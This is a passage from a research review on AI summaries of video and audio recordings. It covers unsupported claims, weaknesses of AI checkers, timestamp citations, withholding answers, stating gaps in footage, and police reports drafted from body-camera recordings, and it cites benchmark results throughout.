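The checking scores are averages over descriptions. Gemini checked with sound, and the other models checked without it. Depending on the model, 86% to 94% of descriptions contained at least one incorrect sentence. As a checker, Gemini found only about 40% of the incorrect sentences. Based on the error rates in the table, flagging every sentence as incorrect would have given an F1 of 35% to 52%, and even the best checker was not clearly better than that.

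Gemini 3 Flash is the model that handled 84% of the pairs in the test by Chen and colleagues. The two measures are different, but the contrast is large enough to need an explanation. Chen and colleagues altered one detail in a short statement about a short video. In *VidOmni-Bench*, a checker has to find plausible errors that a video model generated, in descriptions that average nearly 600 words and often cover long videos. The second task is much closer to checking a real summary. Qwen3-VL-32B did not improve consistently when given more frames, between one and ten per second.

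Kim and colleagues excluded from the test any sentence marked as unknown, meaning the video was too ambiguous for a judgement. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out an important group of claims. In a police report, a sentence that the footage can't settle is an unsupported claim, and perhaps the kind that most needs flagging.

### Judges with the same blind spots

A model that misreads a scene while describing it is likely to misread it again when checking the description. In *VidOmni-Bench*, Gemini's F1 for detecting errors was above 40% on other models' descriptions and 21.9% on its own. Part of that drop may come from Gemini's lower error rate, since F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer. But InternVL3.5 scored only 7.7% on its own descriptions, where about 40% of the sentences were wrong, so rare errors can't be the whole explanation.

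When the researchers added a second model and counted a sentence as incorrect if either model flagged it, the F1 on a model's own descriptions rose from 5.3% to 26.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 7.7% to 24.6% for InternVL3.5. Adding GPT-5 mini raised Gemini's F1 by only three points. Some of the improvement would come simply from flagging more sentences, and the scores are still low.

Checking a summary with a different model doesn't help if both models rely on the same defective input, such as the transcript with the invented sentence about Metformin. A model that does well on clean video may also do worse on poor footage. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models on blurred, noisy and compressed videos, and on videos with misleading subtitles. Models that were more accurate on the original videos were not reliably better at keeping their correct answers on the altered ones, and misleading evidence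 generally did more damage than poor picture quality. A wrong transcript could mislead a checker in a similar way.

### Missing content is harder to notice

Fox and colleagues tested whether judges notice omissions in clinical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. In some pairs, they removed a fact that the transcript established, and in the rest they added or altered a fact. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note lower than the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%.

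Eight versions of the judge ranked the pairs correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. In real use, there is no clean version of the note to compare against. When the judges rated single notes, none could separate notes with omissions from clean ones at an acceptable rate of false alarms. The best of those that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean notes. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation made the judges flag more or fewer notes overall, but didn't make them much better at telling the two kinds apart.

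Fox and colleagues think the reason is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. They therefore had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which turns "Is anything missing?" into a series of questions about what is present. *ARGUS* does something similar when it swaps the two texts. A system that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes.

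Both methods still missed most omissions, and did badly when another part of the note repeated the missing fact. The eight original judges ran without extended reasoning, and a judge from the Gemini family did somewhat better on single notes, so the exact rates may not hold for other models. But judges from both families caught additions more often than omissions. This makes the problem of saying less worse, because a developer who relies on an ordinary AI judge will see that a cautious model invents less, but will miss most of the facts it leaves out.

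### Human labels are not a perfect standard

Researchers test AI checkers against human labels, but people sometimes disagree with each other. In *VidOmni-Bench*, annotators gave a sentence the same label about 76% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50. Kim and colleagues resolved the disputed labels themselves, so the final labels are probably better than that figure suggests. Still, some of the AI checkers' apparent errors will be cases on which people disagree. Reviewers' instructions can also change the error count, as the later section on clinical notes describes.

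Labels for whole summaries have a more systematic problem. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators instead pass a summary when most of it is right. The three-minute summary, with six good claims out of eight, fails by the usual definition, but an annotator judging it by general impression might well pass it.

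The researchers tested this on four collections of written summaries that had one label each. Five AI judges rated every sentence, and the researchers compared using a summary's lowest rating, which follows the strict rule, with using its average. The average matched the existing labels better for all five judges in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

This evidence is indirect, because one mistaken rating can completely change the lowest score but barely move the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of the judges' ratings by hand and found them accurate enough for the comparison. They also reviewed summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence, and found that 61 of these 78 sentences were unsupported.

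The bias affects which judge developers choose. They often pick the one that agrees most with human labels, and if annotators accept summaries with an occasional false sentence, this method will favour a judge that accepts them too.

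## Linking each claim to a moment in the recording

Someone who has to search a whole recording to check a claim may settle on the wrong moment. An *evidence anchor* is meant to prevent this by giving the time interval that supports the claim. In the three-minute example, "A second officer arrived" might have the anchor 2:18–2:24, which a reader could click to watch those six seconds.

The model can write the interval along with the claim, or a separate step can search the recording for support afterward. An interval that the model writes is generated text, so the model can invent it too. A later search looks for the best match to the claim, so it may return something even when nothing in the recording supports the claim. It also doesn't show where the model got the claim. The nod at 0:41 fell between two sampled frames, so the model only guessed that it happened, but a search of the full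 recording would still find good evidence for it.

### Measuring whether the interval is right

The usual measure is *temporal overlap*, or intersection over union (IoU). It divides the time two intervals share by the total time they cover. If a model cites 1:20 to 1:30 and the event lasts from 1:25 to 1:35, the intervals share 5 seconds and cover 15, so the IoU is 5/15, or 0.33. Tests commonly require at least 0.5, so this citation would fail, although a reader who followed it would see the first half of the event.

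IoU also depends on where annotators think an event begins and ends. In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took one model's answers to 870 questions and changed every interval to eight seconds long, keeping its midpoint. The share of correct answers rose from 41.7% to 67.8%, though the model had not located any event more accurately. Always answering "the first ten seconds" earned two thirds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the full test.

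Even a correct interval may not contain enough evidence. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) compared the labels in existing tests with the judgments of people who saw only the frames a model had received. The two differed on whether the evidence was there in 24% to 30% of cases.

### Right answers with wrong intervals

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EvaOmni*, asked 24 models 1,027 multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. The models had to give an answer and the intervals containing the audio and visual evidence, which experts had already marked. A lenient score credits a correct answer according to how many of the marked segments the model's intervals touch at all. The strict score is

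*s* × min(IoU_audio, IoU_visual),

where *s* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Correct answers | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.8% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4% | 70.8% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 43.0% | 19.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (best open model) | 56.8% | 48.4% | 20.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the models, usually found the right part of the video but marked the interval imprecisely. Even when both of its intervals had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, it chose the wrong answer 12% of the time. Some other models did so up to 33% of the time.

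The hardest questions required evidence from several moments. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 79.1% of them correctly, but its strict score on them was 12.3%. Many claims in a summary also need evidence from several moments. For example, "The man became agitated" depends on how he behaved earlier as well as later, so one short anchor can't support it. Across the whole test, replacing the soundtrack with a transcript cut MiMo-V2.5's strict score from 20.5% to 11.6%. The test videos came from platforms such as YouTube. The section on police reports gives localisation scores for body-camera footage.

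### Intervals that don't depend on the event

Jin and colleagues also gave models videos in which every frame was black. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still returned a time interval for 12% of the questions, and for 78% after ordinary training on 2,400 examples with timestamps. Two public models trained for the same task, Time-R1 and TimeZero, returned intervals for 80% and 97%. These intervals are invented citations, similar to the mirages described earlier.

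The training did make the models more accurate on real videos. To find out whether it also made them rely more on the event, the researchers blacked out the frames that showed it, and separately blacked out the same number of frames elsewhere in the video. They then calculated

ψ = log *p*(*y* | other frames removed) − log *p*(*y* | event removed),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gives to the correct interval, and the logarithms are averages per token. If a model reacts equally to any missing footage, ψ is zero. It was about 0.2 for the original Qwen model.

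Six models trained for accuracy got 9 to 20 percentage points more questions right than the original model, but any change in ψ was within the 0.23 that could arise by chance. The models did use the video, since only 24% of one model's newly correct answers stayed correct when the researchers removed the event, compared with 88% when they removed other frames. But the models' confidence in a correct interval depended on the event no more than before training, so a good score on this kind of test is weak evidence that a particular anchor is based on what the footage shows.

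Training directly on the difference raised ψ by 1.63. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, compared with 9.4 for ordinary training on the same examples.

### Scoring citations to video

Research on citations in longer texts has mostly used articles written from several videos. *WikiVideo* (Martin, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 52 news events and 398 videos averaging 80 seconds. The researchers split the opening sections of Wikipedia articles into single claims, and annotators marked which videos supported each claim through pictures, sound or on-screen text. The researchers then rewrote the openings to include only supported claims.

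*Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) describes MiRAGE, a method for scoring such articles that is unrelated to the mirages above. The method splits an article into claims and assigns to each claim the videos cited in the sentence it came from. A judge then gives a support score *S* between 0 and 1, or answers yes or no. In the table, *c* is a claim in the article and *r* is a claim in the human-written reference.

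| Score | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Information precision | Factuality: whether the relevant videos support the article's claims | Average of *S*(*c*, relevant videos) over all *c* |
| Information recall | Coverage: whether the article includes the reference claims | Average of *S*(*r*, article) over all *r* |
| Citation precision | Whether the cited videos support the claims | Average of *S*(*c*, videos cited for *c*) over all *c* |
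| Citation recall | Whether the article includes the reference claims and cites a video that supports them | Average over all *r* of the highest *S*(*r*, sentence), using only sentences that cite a video supporting *r* |

The method measures precision and recall for both information and citations, then combines each pair into an F1 score. Suppose an article makes ten claims. The videos support nine of them, so information precision, which is one minus the unsupported-claim rate, is 90%. The cited videos support only six, so citation precision is 60%, and the other three supported claims cite the wrong video. The reference has 20 claims. The article includes eight of these, for an information recall of 40%, and gives five of the eight a suitable citation, for a citation recall of 25%.

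A less resource-intensive version checks claims against the reference instead of the videos. Like *ARGUS*, it penalises true details that the reference leaves out. Both versions score citations to whole videos rather than to moments. That matters little for an 80-second clip, but a citation to a two-hour body-camera file could get full marks even though the reader would still have to search the file.

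### How well the scores agree with people

On WikiVideo, the researchers used Kendall's tau to compare MiRAGE's rankings with two human rankings. One was based on people's checks of each claim against the videos, and the other on their ratings of the articles' overall quality. Tau is shown here on a scale from −100 (opposite order) to 100 (same order).

| MiRAGE score | Agreement with human checks against the videos | Agreement with human quality ratings |
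|---|---|---|
| Information precision | 73.3 | 20.8 |
| Information recall | −13.3 | 66.6 |
| Citation precision | 26.7 | −10.4 |

These figures come from only three versions of one system, compared on ten topics. One version was an extreme case of adding citations afterwards, because it wrote its article without any information from the videos and a search tool then attached a video to every sentence.

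For written sources, citation precision agreed well with human judgments, at 79.2. Agreement was weaker for video, probably because of the judge. The best judge for video alone was right 79.6% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, and it received only one small frame every two seconds. Using a different judge lowered the agreement between citation precision and the human checks from 26.7 to −6.7.

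Agreement between human quality ratings and human checks of the articles against the videos was also low, at 11.9, so readers may like an article that the videos don't support.

### Building a cited article from video

*MARQUIS* (Chakraborty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage system that produces such citations. The system first splits a request into about 23 short searches and combines the results. A video model then extracts single claims from each video, with the video's name and, where available, a timestamp. Another model estimates the probability that the video supports each claim, so the system can drop claims below 0.5. Finally, a language model writes the article from the remaining claims, without access to the videos.

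The simplest version prints the claims as a list. Another groups them by theme, summarises each group and rewrites the result as prose. A third breaks the request into questions, has a model answer them from the videos and asks follow-up questions where information is missing. The first two versions don't use the soundtrack, so they could not have reported the door slam.

*Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how these and other systems did on 19 requests. All the systems received the relevant videos, so the scores don't depend on finding them.

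| System | Human rating (1–5) | Information precision | Information recall | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MARQUIS*, follow-up questions | 3.83 | 34.7% | 31.3% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| *MARQUIS*, grouped claims | 3.12 | 77.6% | 40.4% | 64.3% | 22.6% |
| Baseline from WikiVideo | 3.09 | 76.4% | 41.0% | 61.7% | 22.8% |
| *MARQUIS*, list of claims | 2.67 | 71.1% | 39.4% | 60.4% | 23.7% |

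The version people rated highest had one of the lowest citation scores. The organisers say this is because it declines to answer when the evidence is insufficient, which improves human ratings but lowers MiRAGE scores. Chakraborty and colleagues add that on a few topics the system failed to answer questions that the videos could have answered, which left articles empty or nearly empty and lowered its average.

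The version of *MARQUIS* with grouped claims had the highest citation precision of any system, but by MiRAGE's estimate about a third of its claims lacked support in the cited video. On one request about a typhoon in Alaska, its information precision was 91.4% and its citation precision was 8.6%. No other version did much better on that request, so the scoring may be partly responsible.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a rival system that locates the relevant moments before it writes claims. The system came within 0.01 points of the top human rating and had a citation precision of 49.8%. *TRACE* presents this as evidence that MiRAGE is a reliable substitute for human judgment, but one system doing well on both measures is weak evidence. Across the submissions, agreement between citation precision and human ratings was negative (−33.1 or −15.9, depending on the judge). Some of the same researchers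 created WikiVideo, MiRAGE and *MARQUIS*, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Facts the model already knew

A model can also write a true claim from memory and attach a video to it. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of videos affects an article by giving one writing system the results of ten search methods on WikiVideo. They compared the quality of each search with the resulting MiRAGE scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, search quality had a correlation of 0.65 with factuality and −0.58 with coverage, so better searches went with slightly less complete articles. But in their tests on written sources, searches that found more of the needed information generally led to more complete reports.

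Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model could cover the main facts from its training data, which probably included these events from 2015 to 2023, and that the videos mainly helped it get those facts right. They did not test this explanation directly. Coverage also varied little, from 86.6% to 90.9%, so the negative correlation may mean less than it seems to. But information from training does get into these articles. In the WikiVideo study, an article about the 2019 Notre-Dame fire included details found in none of the videos, even though the instructions forbade outside knowledge.

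A model has no such memory of a private encounter on a porch, but if it guesses what happened, a later search can still match that guess to a plausible moment in the recording.

### A correct link to a wrong claim

Suppose the false claim "The man slammed the door" has the anchor 1:21–1:23. The slam is at 1:22, so the anchor is in the right place and could get a perfect IoU. A reader who follows it hears the slam but can't see the door, so they can confirm that a door closed loudly but not who closed it.

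The link may make this error harder to catch, because the reader who follows it finds a slam at the moment the summary gives. A timestamp also makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. The section on human review covers whether links help reviewers in practice.

A safer system would split the claim in two. "A door closed loudly" keeps its anchor at 1:22, and "the man closed it" needs its own anchor, which the recording can't provide. The system then has to check whether the cited interval supports the exact wording, a task judges still do poorly on video. Links also don't show what a summary leaves out. No claim mentions the man's request for a lawyer, so a reader who follows every link may never hear it.

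## Withholding claims and stating what was not recorded

The three-minute recording has no anchor for "the man closed the door", so a careful system should leave that claim out. *Withholding* means declining to state something because the input does not establish it. But withholding alone can mislead. If the summary puts the man on the porch in one sentence and beside a blue car in the next, a reader can't tell that the picture was dark for 25 seconds in between. The summary also needs a *gap statement*, a note of which time, place or sense is missing. Most of the research is about withholding, which researchers usually test with single questions.

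### When frames show two actions but not their order

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, asked models which of two actions in a video happened first. In one video, someone opens a notebook and turns on a lamp. The researchers gave models four selections of frames from it:

| Frames | Correct answer | Qwen3-VL-32B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four, including the two key moments | Notebook first | Notebook first |
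| Four, from the start and end only | Unclear | Lamp first |
| Six, including the two key moments | Notebook first | Notebook first |
| Six, from the start and end only | Unclear | Lamp first |

The frames from the start show a closed notebook and an unlit lamp, and those from the end show the notebook open and the lamp lit. The frames prove that both changes happened, but not which came first.

The test has 579 of these sets, called event families. Each family uses one stretch of video, one question and four selections of frames. Because two selections of the same size can have different correct answers, a model can't do well just by withholding claims whenever it has few frames. Claude drafted the questions and labels, and at least two people checked each one.

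An action counts as established if the frames show it, or show a change that only that action could cause, such as a lamp that is off and later lit. A lamp already lit in the first frame doesn't establish that someone turned it on, because it may have been on all along. Of the 2,316 selections, 1,127 don't establish the order of the two actions. The frames establish neither action in 277, only one action in 240, and both actions but not their order in 610.

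Models could answer A, B or "unclear", and were instructed to choose "unclear" unless the images established the order. The researchers asked every question twice with the letters swapped, so a preference for one letter would not help. A model that always answered "unclear" would get 48.7% of the questions right, and six of the 16 open setups did worse. The researchers therefore also report how often a model gets a whole family right, which takes eight correct answers. Always answering "unclear" does this for only 1.2% of families.

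| Model | Correct when frames settle the order | Withheld when they don't | Whole family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 96.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 69.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 32.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6% | 68.3% | 20.0% |
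| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The first three models are closed, and the rest have public weights. The best open model, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning, puts events in order about as well as the closed models but withholds claims less reliably. A test that forced a choice would rank MiniCPM-V4.7 slightly above Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though it withholds claims less than a quarter as often when it should.

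### One visible action often prompts an answer

The open models withheld most reliably when the frames established neither action. Qwen3-VL-32B withheld in 74.4% of those cases, but in only 6.5% of cases where the frames established one action and 24.4% where they established both.

These cases mostly come from different videos, so Feng and colleagues made 1,053 further selections from 400 of the families, keeping each question the same but changing which actions the frames established. Every model withheld an answer less often when the frames established one action than when they established neither. The drop was 4 to 9 points for the closed models and 19 to 75 points for the open ones, apart from LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, which almost never withholds. Seven of the 12 open models that ran without reasoning gave an order for the actions in at least 87% of the one-action selections, even in families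 where they had withheld when neither action was visible.

Six of those 12 models were also asked separately whether the frames established each action. Five of the six still put both actions in order in 69% to 100% of the cases where they had correctly answered that only one was established, usually placing the visible action first.

The guesses were somewhat better than chance. Without any frames, models that chose from the descriptions matched the true order about half the time. With insufficient frames, the answers that named the same action under both letter orders were right in 58% to 84% of families, depending on the model. The frames evidently contain hints about the order without establishing it. In a summary, many such guesses would be true but unsupported, like the claim that the man nodded.

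When a recording of a police encounter has a gap in the middle, there is usually relevant footage before and after it. If these results carry over to summaries, that footage will make a model more likely to fill the gap.

### Reasoning before answering

Feng and colleagues compared four open models with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning improved both ordering and withholding in all four. For Qwen3-VL-32B, correct withholding rose by about 45 points when the frames established one or both actions, but by only 5 points when they established neither. The models' rate of answering "unclear" when the frames settled the order rose by at most 4 points, so they did not simply become more cautious. Two of the comparisons each used a single model with reasoning switched on or off, so differences in training can't explain the gains there.

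Reasoning can also lead a model to an answer that the recording doesn't support. In one case, the question was whether someone placed a green or a red triangular piece on a table first. The green piece was already there in the first frame, and Qwen3.8-27B reasoned that it "must have been placed before red". That follows only if someone placed both pieces during the recorded segment, which the question did not guarantee. On selections like this one, the open models that used reasoning withheld an answer only 11% to 57% of the time, compared with 80% to 94% for the closed models. The scoring is strict, and many people would make the same inference, but a police report should say that an officer watched a man put something on the table only if the footage shows him doing it.

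### Answers that depend on the number of frames

In *VirtueBench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how the correct answer to a question changes as a model receives more frames from a long video. They took 1,328 questions from existing tests and sampled each video at up to five levels, from 64 to 1,024 frames. Annotators wrote a separate correct answer for each level. If the frames lacked the evidence, the correct answer was that the video did not provide enough information.

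One question was about the grandsons of Gucci's founder. The family tree in the video was too fragmentary to answer it at 64 frames, but showed four grandsons at 1,024. The chat version of GPT-5 answered correctly at 64 frames, probably from general knowledge. An ordinary test would count that answer as correct and an honest refusal as wrong, because it compares every answer with the full video.

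The published scores imply that about 38% of the questions were unanswerable at 64 frames. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly declined 80.2% of these, but it answered only 30.1% of the answerable ones correctly. The chat version of GPT-5 declined only 19.8% of the unanswerable questions but answered 61.7% of the answerable ones correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more balanced, at 58.0% and 59.5%. Several open models almost never declined, including InternVL3.5-38B at 0.6%. All 25 models in the test are now out of date, so the range of behaviour is more useful than the ranking.

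Gemini 2.5 Flash declined only 23.0% of the unanswerable questions at 1,024 frames. Longer inputs may make a model more likely to answer, but the comparison with shorter inputs is weak because fewer than half the questions had a version with that many frames, and only about 15% of those were unanswerable. *EvOrderBench* avoids this problem by changing the evidence while keeping the number of frames the same.

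### How much instructions help

In their main test, Yu and colleagues told the models to answer only from the frames and not to guess if the frames were insufficient. When they removed the instruction not to guess, correct refusals fell by nearly half for most of the models that had been declining to answer. Telling a model to rely on the evidence is therefore not enough. The earlier research on absent images also found that such an instruction could make models invent details more often.

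Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, measured the effect of explicitly allowing "I don't know". They used 1,404 pairs of simulated physics questions. In half of the pairs, the second video hid the outcome behind a wall or stopped before it was settled. In the other half, the video stayed the same and the question became unanswerable. Their score is

accuracy × max(0, correct withholding rate − false withholding rate),

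so a model that always declines and a model that never declines both get zero.

When the prompt did not mention declining to answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld an answer on 30% of the unanswerable items. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient raised the rate to 83%. Its accuracy on answerable items stayed at 72%, though the share it wrongly declined rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. The score therefore rose from about 0.20 to 0.56. GPT-5 Pro's rate of correct withholding rose from 18% to 64%.

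The models also detected impossible questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. The results are therefore less encouraging for summaries, where the gap is in the footage and no question points to it.

Models often contain the information needed to decide when to withhold a claim. A simple classifier applied to the internal values of an open Qwen model could tell answerable from unanswerable videos, even for kinds of scenes it had not been trained on. Its best score was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whisper's decoder also contained such information when it transcribed noise.

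Stricter wording brings less benefit once the prompt already explains when to decline. Feng and colleagues tried other prompts on four models, and none improved both ordering and withholding. The most explicit prompt raised Gemma 4 12B's correct withholding from 68.3% to 94.5%, but lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 18.8% when the frames settled the order. The model declined more often even when it had enough evidence to answer. A developer who measured only invented claims would see the improvement and miss the drop in accuracy.

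### Missing views and poor pictures

A model may recognise bad footage more easily than missing footage. In *RevisitQA*, Zhong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models on 2,577 questions about short videos in which the camera repeatedly leaves a place and returns, and things can change while it is away. The median model answered 55.5% of the answerable questions correctly and declined to answer only 30.3% of the unanswerable ones.

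The median model declined to answer 62.3% of the time when the frames were of low visual quality and 26.6% of the time when the necessary view was missing. The questions in the two groups differ, so picture quality may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern makes sense, because blur is visible in a frame, while nothing in two clear frames shows that a shove happened between them.

Earlier footage can make the problem worse. In one video, a mechanic holds a bottle of lubricant at 16 seconds and a red cloth at 23 seconds. Asked at that point what the mechanic was holding, nine models chose the bottle. Zhong and colleagues then gave five models only the latest 16 frames before each question. The models' median rate of correct withholding rose from 22.7% to 34.6%, while their accuracy on answerable questions fell from 63.5% to 60.9%. Earlier frames helped with questions about the past, but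 they also supplied plausible answers to questions that could no longer be answered from the footage.

### Answering less in order to err less

Another way to withhold is to have a model state its confidence in each answer and discard answers below a threshold. Researchers describe the result with two figures:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

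(Coverage in this sense is unrelated to coverage gaps.) In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) measured both for Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, on 300 multiple-choice questions.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Risk | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 296 |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 292 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 191 |
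| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 52 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 avoids 52 wrong answers but gives up 53 correct ones. Raising it again to 0.92 avoids another 17 wrong answers and gives up 122 correct ones.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm an error does. Suppose a correct statement is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *c*. A statement with probability *p* of being correct is worth making if *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means

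*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong statement does as much harm as a correct one does good, a summary should include a claim only when its probability of being correct is above 0.5. If a wrong statement does nine times as much harm, that threshold rises to 0.9. A police report should therefore have a much higher threshold than a caption for a holiday video, even if the same model writes both.

The rule works only if confidence falls when evidence is removed. Ortiz tested this by reducing the input from about 18 frames to six. The model's average confidence barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.80, and Ortiz concludes that the model cannot detect when it lacks evidence. The data support a milder conclusion. With no threshold, risk rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so six frames were enough for most questions and a large drop in confidence was not warranted. At a threshold of 0.71, coverage dropped from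 63.7% to 53.7% and risk stayed at about 9%. Ortiz illustrates overconfidence with a question about two dogs, which the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 on the full set of frames and incorrectly with 0.70 on six. A threshold of 0.71 would have withheld that incorrect answer.

A more serious limitation for official records is that risk counts only wrong answers, and an unsupported answer can be right. A model may be 95% confident that the man nodded, and that confidence might be justified over many recordings. No threshold on the chance of being right will remove such a claim, so the system also has to check whether the input contains evidence for it.

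*RevisitQA* shows that some models are poor at judging when to withhold an answer. The median model answered 81.2% of the questions and got 48.7% of those answers wrong. Fewer than half of the questions it refused were unanswerable.

### Telling the reader what is missing

The simplest gap statement is "[inaudible]", which transcribers write when they can't make out what someone says. It marks where words are missing, so a reader knows where to listen. It does not show how much speech is missing or why, unless the transcriber adds a time range and a reason, such as wind or two people talking at once. It differs from a note that nobody spoke, because an unclear answer and no answer can mean different things in an interview. Some draft police reports contain bracketed placeholders, which the next section covers.

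Ordinary software can detect black frames and missing soundtracks, and it can use file times to detect when no camera was running. *EgoWitness* (2026), a collection of footage from six people who wore cameras over seven days, has a timeline with a blank wherever a recording is missing. The software can also count the frames it passed to the model. Other gaps take more understanding to detect. A camera may be working while the important event happens behind its wearer, and someone has to realise that the event is relevant before they can report that it was out of view.

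An exhaustive list would be useless, however. When a summary is made from 180 frames, a reader needs one sentence about the sampling rate, not an entry for each of the 179 intervals between frames. The dark 25 seconds need a separate statement because the man moved from the porch to the car during them.

### Summarisers that track missing evidence

Some systems keep a record of what they have not established. *OACap* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a quick pass over a video and writes a draft, then checks it for unsupported claims, conflicting evidence, missing events and uncertain timing. If the evidence it already has can resolve a problem, it edits the draft. Otherwise it looks at the video again, for example by sampling a few seconds more densely, enlarging part of a frame or reading on-screen text. It stops when it has resolved the important gaps or used up its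 budget, or when another look seems unlikely to help.

Denser sampling could recover the nod, but what happened while the lens was covered is lost. When the system can't resolve a claim, it either hedges or omits it, and neither tells the reader what is missing. "The man may have run to the car" gives the reader a guess, and leaving the sentence out hides the gap. The system keeps a list of unresolved gaps while it works, so a developer could presumably print that list with the summary.

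On Shi and colleagues' test, the method raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 66.5 to 87.2 out of 100, but two other models gained only 1.9 and 5.2 points. Most of the score balances the accuracy of a caption's claims against its coverage of the main events, and the rest measures coverage of smaller details. A caption earns no points for stating a gap in the recording. The researchers excluded videos in which more than 15% of the frames were black or more than 30% were blurred, so the test contains little of the footage for which such statements matter most.

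In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) look for missing evidence in long written conversations. To understand a message such as "she agreed to it" in a summary, the reader needs to know who agreed and to what. Their system finds messages that depend on something earlier and writes a search query for each one. The query describes the missing information without guessing what it is, since a wrong guess would lead the search to the wrong messages. The system then retrieves the relevant messages from a history of up to 160,000 tokens.

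The same approach could help with a long recorded interview. But Min and Song's system fills gaps without reporting them. They counted a gap only if earlier messages resolved it, so they did not test what a summary should do when the explanation was never recorded.

### The three-minute example with its gaps stated

A version of the earlier summary that withholds the unsupported claims and states the gaps might read:

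> An officer walked up to a house (0:05), where a man in a grey jacket stood on the porch (0:20). The officer asked whether he lived there (0:39). No answer is audible. From 1:10 to 1:35 something covered the lens, and the recording has only sound. A door closed loudly at 1:22, but the recording does not show who closed it. At 1:36 the man was standing beside a blue car. The recording does not show how he got there. A second officer arrived at 2:20. At 2:40 the man asked for a lawyer. This summary is based on the full soundtrack and one video frame per second, so it may miss gestures and other brief movements.

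The note at the end distinguishes between what the recording lacks and what only the model's input lacked. Nobody can tell from this file who closed the door, but a reader who wants to know how the man answered can play the video from 0:39 and see him nod. A summary that said the recording shows no answer would have been wrong, and would have given the reader no reason to check.

The summary now has no unsupported claims and leaves out only one of the seven items on the reviewer's list, the nod. Deleting every statement about what was not recorded would leave both counts unchanged, but the reader would know much less about how far to trust the account.

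### Whether any benchmark scores gap statements

None of the benchmarks described here scores statements about missing information in full summaries of recordings. The questions in *EvOrderBench*, *VirtueBench*, *TRAPSBench* and *RevisitQA* all point the model to the missing fact. A model writing a summary has to detect the gap without that help, decide whether it matters and describe it correctly.

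Existing scores for summaries can discourage statements about what was not recorded. *ARGUS* would count a note about a covered lens as an invention unless the human writer also mentioned it. According to the organisers of the shared task on cited articles, declining to answer also lowers MiRAGE scores.

The closest test, *APTInvestBench* (2026), comes from computer security, where AI systems investigate intrusions using computer logs and write a report. It removes the evidence for a particular action, then checks whether the report omits the action, expresses uncertainty about it or still asserts it. A similar test for video could cover the lens for a few seconds and compare the summaries before and after. In *APTInvestBench*, however, even reports based on complete logs covered the chosen actions in only 24.2% of cases for one group of systems and 12.5% for another. If a report would have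 omitted the action anyway, omitting it after the evidence is removed doesn't show that the system became more careful.

A fair test would also have to penalise summaries that falsely report gaps in the recording. For instance, a summary could mark the man's clear request for a lawyer as "[inaudible]". This might not change its unsupported-claim rate, and a reader would probably take the mark as a sign of care and not listen to the passage.

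## Police reports from body-worn cameras

According to Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, an officer's written report of an incident guides charges and plea negotiations, and it is often the main account behind the outcome of a case because nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. Hundreds of US police departments now use Draft One, which writes the first version of the report from the officer's body-camera recording. Its maker, Axon, is also the largest supplier of body cameras to American police.

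### From the microphone to the signature

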